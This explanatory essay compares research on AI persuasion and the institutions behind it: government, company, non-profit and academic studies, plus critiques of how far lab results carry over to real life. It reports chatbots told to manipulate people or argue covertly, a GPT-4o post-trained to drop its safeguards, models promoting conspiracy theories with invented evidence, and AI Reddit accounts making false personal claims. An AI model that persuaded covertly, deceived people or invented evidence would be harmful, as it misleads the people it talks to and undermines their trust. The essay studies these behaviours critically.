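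In one of the experiments, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept the feed that Meta's algorithm chose. The change had no detectable effect on political polarisation. In September 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation in November 2020, partway through the experiment. By their estimate, the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual for much of the study, so the result may not apply to Meta's ordinary algorithm. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, which did describe the feed as it was at the time.

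The institute couldn't distort a study in this way, because it doesn't run the chatbots people use. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues were able to test both versions. But like Meta, the institute controls the raw data, and academics who work with it have the same independence by permission when someone asks them for a transcript.

### OpenAI, MIT and Google DeepMind

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked papers on chatbots and well-being. In the main trial, 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. A computer assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The institute's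 attachment trial, which started a few weeks later, avoided this problem for its main question by randomly assigning how warm the chatbot was.

OpenAI also contributed an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which no university could have done. It suggested that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group. Experiments with paid volunteers can't provide this kind of evidence, because the researchers decide what the volunteers talk about. However, outsiders have to trust the results, because only OpenAI can repeat the analysis.

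Google DeepMind published experiments on harmful manipulation in March 2026. About 10,000 people in Britain, the US and India discussed public policy, money or health with a model that sometimes had instructions to manipulate them. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not reliably predict its success. The company released the materials needed to repeat the experiments, which many academic teams don't do. It sells AI, so it has a commercial motive that the institute lacks. Outsiders can't know whether either organisation ran other experiments and didn't publish the results.

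### Chatbots in three national elections

University researchers have also run large persuasion experiments without a company or a government as co-author. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change how people intended to vote in elections in the US, Canada and Poland. David Rand is an author of both this *Nature* paper and the joint study in *Science*, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* points out, and so is Hause Lin. The two papers are therefore not fully independent, although only the *Science* study has government authors.

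Participants first said which issue mattered most to them, though some Americans chose a personal quality instead. They then had a short conversation (three rounds in the US) with a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates. The table shows the effect on the share who said they would vote for that candidate if the election were held that day.

| Election | Participants | Candidate promoted | Effect on intended vote (pp) |
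|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris | 3.1 |
| | | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney | 8.4 |
| | | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares people whose chatbot promoted the candidate with people whose chatbot promoted the opponent, so it combines the effects of persuasion in both directions. In the US, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot.

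Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The smallest group had 49. If opinions varied as much as in the institute's study, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more with groups of 50. The effects here were roughly 10 to 23 points, large enough to study without a government's recruiting budget.

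The American fieldwork ran from 22 August to 2 November 2024, three days before the vote. The pre-election rules for civil servants would make it very hard for the institute to run chatbots that argue for and against named candidates so close to a British vote.

The universities' freedom allowed them to mislead participants. Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral and explained only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. Nature Asia's press summary (2025) says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's supplement.

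### Reviews that anyone can read

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, so readers can see how the paper changed. The reviews of the joint study in *Science* are not public.

The first draft covered only the American election and the Massachusetts vote. It linked the AI's success to politeness, evidence and replies tailored to what the person had said. One referee objected that this was only a correlation and asked for experiments on the strategies. By July 2025 the researchers had added the Canadian and Polish elections. In both, they told some chatbots not to use facts, and in Poland they told others not to personalise. Without facts, the effect on voting for Poilievre fell from 9.8 percentage points to about 2.9. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in Poland, and the researchers changed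 their explanation accordingly.

The same referee complained about the number of statistical tests. There were 179 for the American election alone, according to the published supplement. Even if the chatbots had no effect on anything, about nine of these would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The researchers at first argued that they didn't need to correct for this, but the referee insisted, and the final version includes a correction.

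Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, who signed their reports, also examined the analysis code. They found that it reproduced the main results, but said that some of the statistics were too advanced for them to assess fully and suggested asking a specialist. They also found leftover placeholder text, "REPLACE STUFF HERE", in the supplement. Nai and Vargiu later wrote the commentary that accompanied the *Nature* paper, and readers may not have realized that they had already reviewed it.

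Publishing the reviews would be an easy way to improve the joint studies. Readers could see whether the reviewers had challenged the institute's role, asked for the transcripts or noticed that the number of participants was wrong.

### Conspiracy theories and a non-profit partner

Universities can also get engineering help from non-profits, a third kind of partner besides governments and AI companies. Academics at several universities worked with staff of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, on *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

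The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o post-trained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the increase to 4.6 points but hardly changed the decrease. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it.

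The institute was founded to study questions like this about dangerous capabilities, but the team answered this one without it. Costello and colleagues also put the conversations from the first experiment online for anyone to browse, although many contain invented evidence for false theories. The institute, by contrast, withholds conversations about subjects such as the state pension age, partly because someone might use them to train a persuasive model. At least one of these policies must be based on a wrong estimate of the risk. Conversations that people can only browse are less useful for training, but the universities' example still makes the institute's blanket rule harder to defend.

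### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, people were paid to have a particular conversation. Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski of Columbia and Joshua Kalla of Yale instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on AI risk, funded their field experiment, which they report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

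The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people were randomly divided into three groups:

- 1,422 had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation.
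- 1,106 had an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers picked basic income because few people have firm opinions on it and it can come up in any conversation about work or money. Participants received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval roughly 0 to 0.069), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). On a yes-or-no version of one question, covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, an effect that could easily be zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

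The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to discuss basic income. After five weeks it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

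Rarity doesn't explain everything, however. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this increase estimates the effect on people who had such a conversation because of their assignment:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

If low exposure were the only problem, this figure would be close to 0.36. It is about a fifth of that, so the weakness of the message mattered more than its rarity. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations had offered few, but their views changed no more.

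The tenfold difference exaggerates the contrast in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while some covert messages were weeks old. In the institute's *Science* study, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate here, it would fall to about 0.14, or four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which could have tested this. They understandably cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small, but this left out a comparison they had preregistered.

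Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading than the ordinary one, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that used such a chatbot might lose customers.

The ethics procedure was light for a study that involved secretly arguing with people for two months. Yale and Columbia both classed it as exempt, an American category for research that doesn't need full committee review. The consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which each conversation lasted about 15 minutes, had approval from both Oxford and the institute.

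### Do paid surveys overstate AI's influence?

The field experiment gives some support to a criticism that three writers had made of the joint studies that autumn. Felix Simon, an Oxford academic, accepts the institute's findings but doubts that they will matter as much outside an experiment. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that persuading someone is the easy part and getting their attention is harder.

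Forethought, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about how AI compares with expert humans in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Linch accepts that AI beat professional canvassers but calls the settings "quite contrived". Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between that of an average person and an average professional.

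In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and points to the November 2026 midterm elections in the US. One campaign reported that its chatbots got replies from only 1.7 per cent of the voters they texted. At that rate, even if every voter who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift among all those texted would be only 0.17 points.

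Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of AI-generated adverts by spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Adverts differ from conversations, though, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Republicans might also have done worse without the adverts. The evidence gives no reason to believe that AI swung any votes, but it can't establish that persuasion in experiments never carries over to real life.

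There is some evidence that AI can persuade people who haven't been paid to read its arguments. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. But the accounts also made false claims about themselves, such as being a rape victim, and the forum attracts people who are open to argument. Academic independence did not protect the forum's users or the university's reputation, and after Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the findings would not be published, so outsiders can't check them.

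Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, considered both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. According to Simon, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. If that is right, AI could be useful to campaigns without being dramatically persuasive.

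The institute's researchers had raised the main objection in the *Science* paper. In a passage that Velez and colleagues quote, Hackenburg and colleagues called people's attention "a critical bottleneck" and wrote that it was unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey. They left the practical impact of more persuasive models to future research. Because the paper acknowledges these limits, the criticism applies more to headlines about the study than to the study itself.

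The field experiment supports the critics in cases where a company secretly slips opinions into ordinary conversations. It is weaker evidence about a voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for, or an activist group whose chatbot argues openly with people who want to talk. Its instructions were also restrained, and it didn't use the persuasion training and dense factual argument that made the institute's chatbots effective. Paid surveys probably overstate AI's average influence on the public, but they still give a reasonable estimate of its influence on people who choose to have the conversation.

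### Who controlled the question, the AI and the data

| Study | Who set the question | People | Access to the AI or platform | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint *Science* study | Institute staff and academics | 42,357 | Commercial services and downloadable models | Aggregated data and code |
| Meta's 2020 feed experiment | Academics and Meta staff | About 44,800 | Meta changed its own feed | Data for approved researchers, through an archive |
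| *Nature* election study | Academics | 5,954, plus 501 in Massachusetts | Commercial services and downloadable models | The reviews, and a supplement with every prompt |
| 2026 conspiracy study | Academics and a non-profit | 3,996 | Commercial models, one with safeguards removed | Conversations from the first experiment |
| Covert persuasion | Academics | 3,160 | Commercial models on the researchers' own service | The registered plan and full instructions |

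The institute's study had by far the most participants of the AI experiments, but none of the teams needed a government to get access to a model. Academics also did the most realistic study. Velez and colleagues would have paid out about $230,000 if every participant had earned every payment and there was one paid task a week in the first month. That is similar to the roughly £157,000 that the institute's contest with expert humans may have cost.

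Meta was the only partner that could alter a real product for people who were already using it. Universities can imitate this by building their own service, as Velez and colleagues did, but fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they emailed enrolled. Those who enrolled were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general.

### Capability and exposure

Research on persuasive AI can examine capability, meaning how much a chatbot can influence someone who talks to it, or exposure, meaning how often people have such conversations. AISI has mostly studied capability. It described the aim of the *Science* study as understanding what makes conversational AI persuasive, and the petition and expert-human studies were also about capability.

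State sponsorship could explain this choice. An organisation founded to test dangerous capabilities will tend to see persuasion as another capability to test. Officials would also have had trouble approving a realistic study of exposure, because a British minister would struggle to defend a government chatbot that secretly argued with citizens about welfare payments for eight weeks, even if they had signed consent forms.

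But academics working without the institute also measured capability, in the *Nature* study, both conspiracy studies and the Oxford experiments that led to the institute's programme. A survey experiment is quick and gives a clear result, while the field experiment took over three months and needed a whole chatbot service. The habits of the discipline probably explain the choice better than pressure from ministers does. The institute has also studied exposure, in a British survey which found that 13 per cent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote.

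That figure can be consistent with a much lower one from Anthropic, which Velez and colleagues cite. In late September 2026, only about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. The survey counted people, whereas Anthropic counted conversations. If users had 40 conversations a month each, they would average 0.2 about elections at that rate, so as many as one user in five could have had one. The countries, dates and chatbots also differ.

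The institute is unusually well placed to settle such questions. It could ask each AI company it works with how many British users discuss politics in a month, how long they talk and whether they or the chatbot raise the subject. Nobody would have to read private conversations, and university co-authors could help define the categories so that the companies' answers were comparable. The companies might refuse, or agree only if the institute did not name them. Even a range of figures from unnamed companies would help the public judge the danger more than another experiment showing that chatbots can persuade paid participants.

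### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have organised their institutes differently. The US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Canada's institute pays for academic research through CIFAR, a research organisation, an arrangement closer to a grant than to co-authorship. Japan's institute has focused on guidance for testing AI systems. Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, so its staff could be both government-backed researchers and academics without a joint affiliation.

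The European Union's AI Office is a regulator. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies with the most advanced models should assess. The EU can therefore get companies to do some of this research, but it then has to judge evidence from those it regulates.

Of the experiments compared here, only the British ones have authors from a state AI institute. Britain may not be unique, since other institutes may have worked on smaller human studies or published them in other languages. With only British examples to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the programme's success came from the institutional arrangement and how much from the few researchers who happened to be in Oxford and London when the government began hiring.
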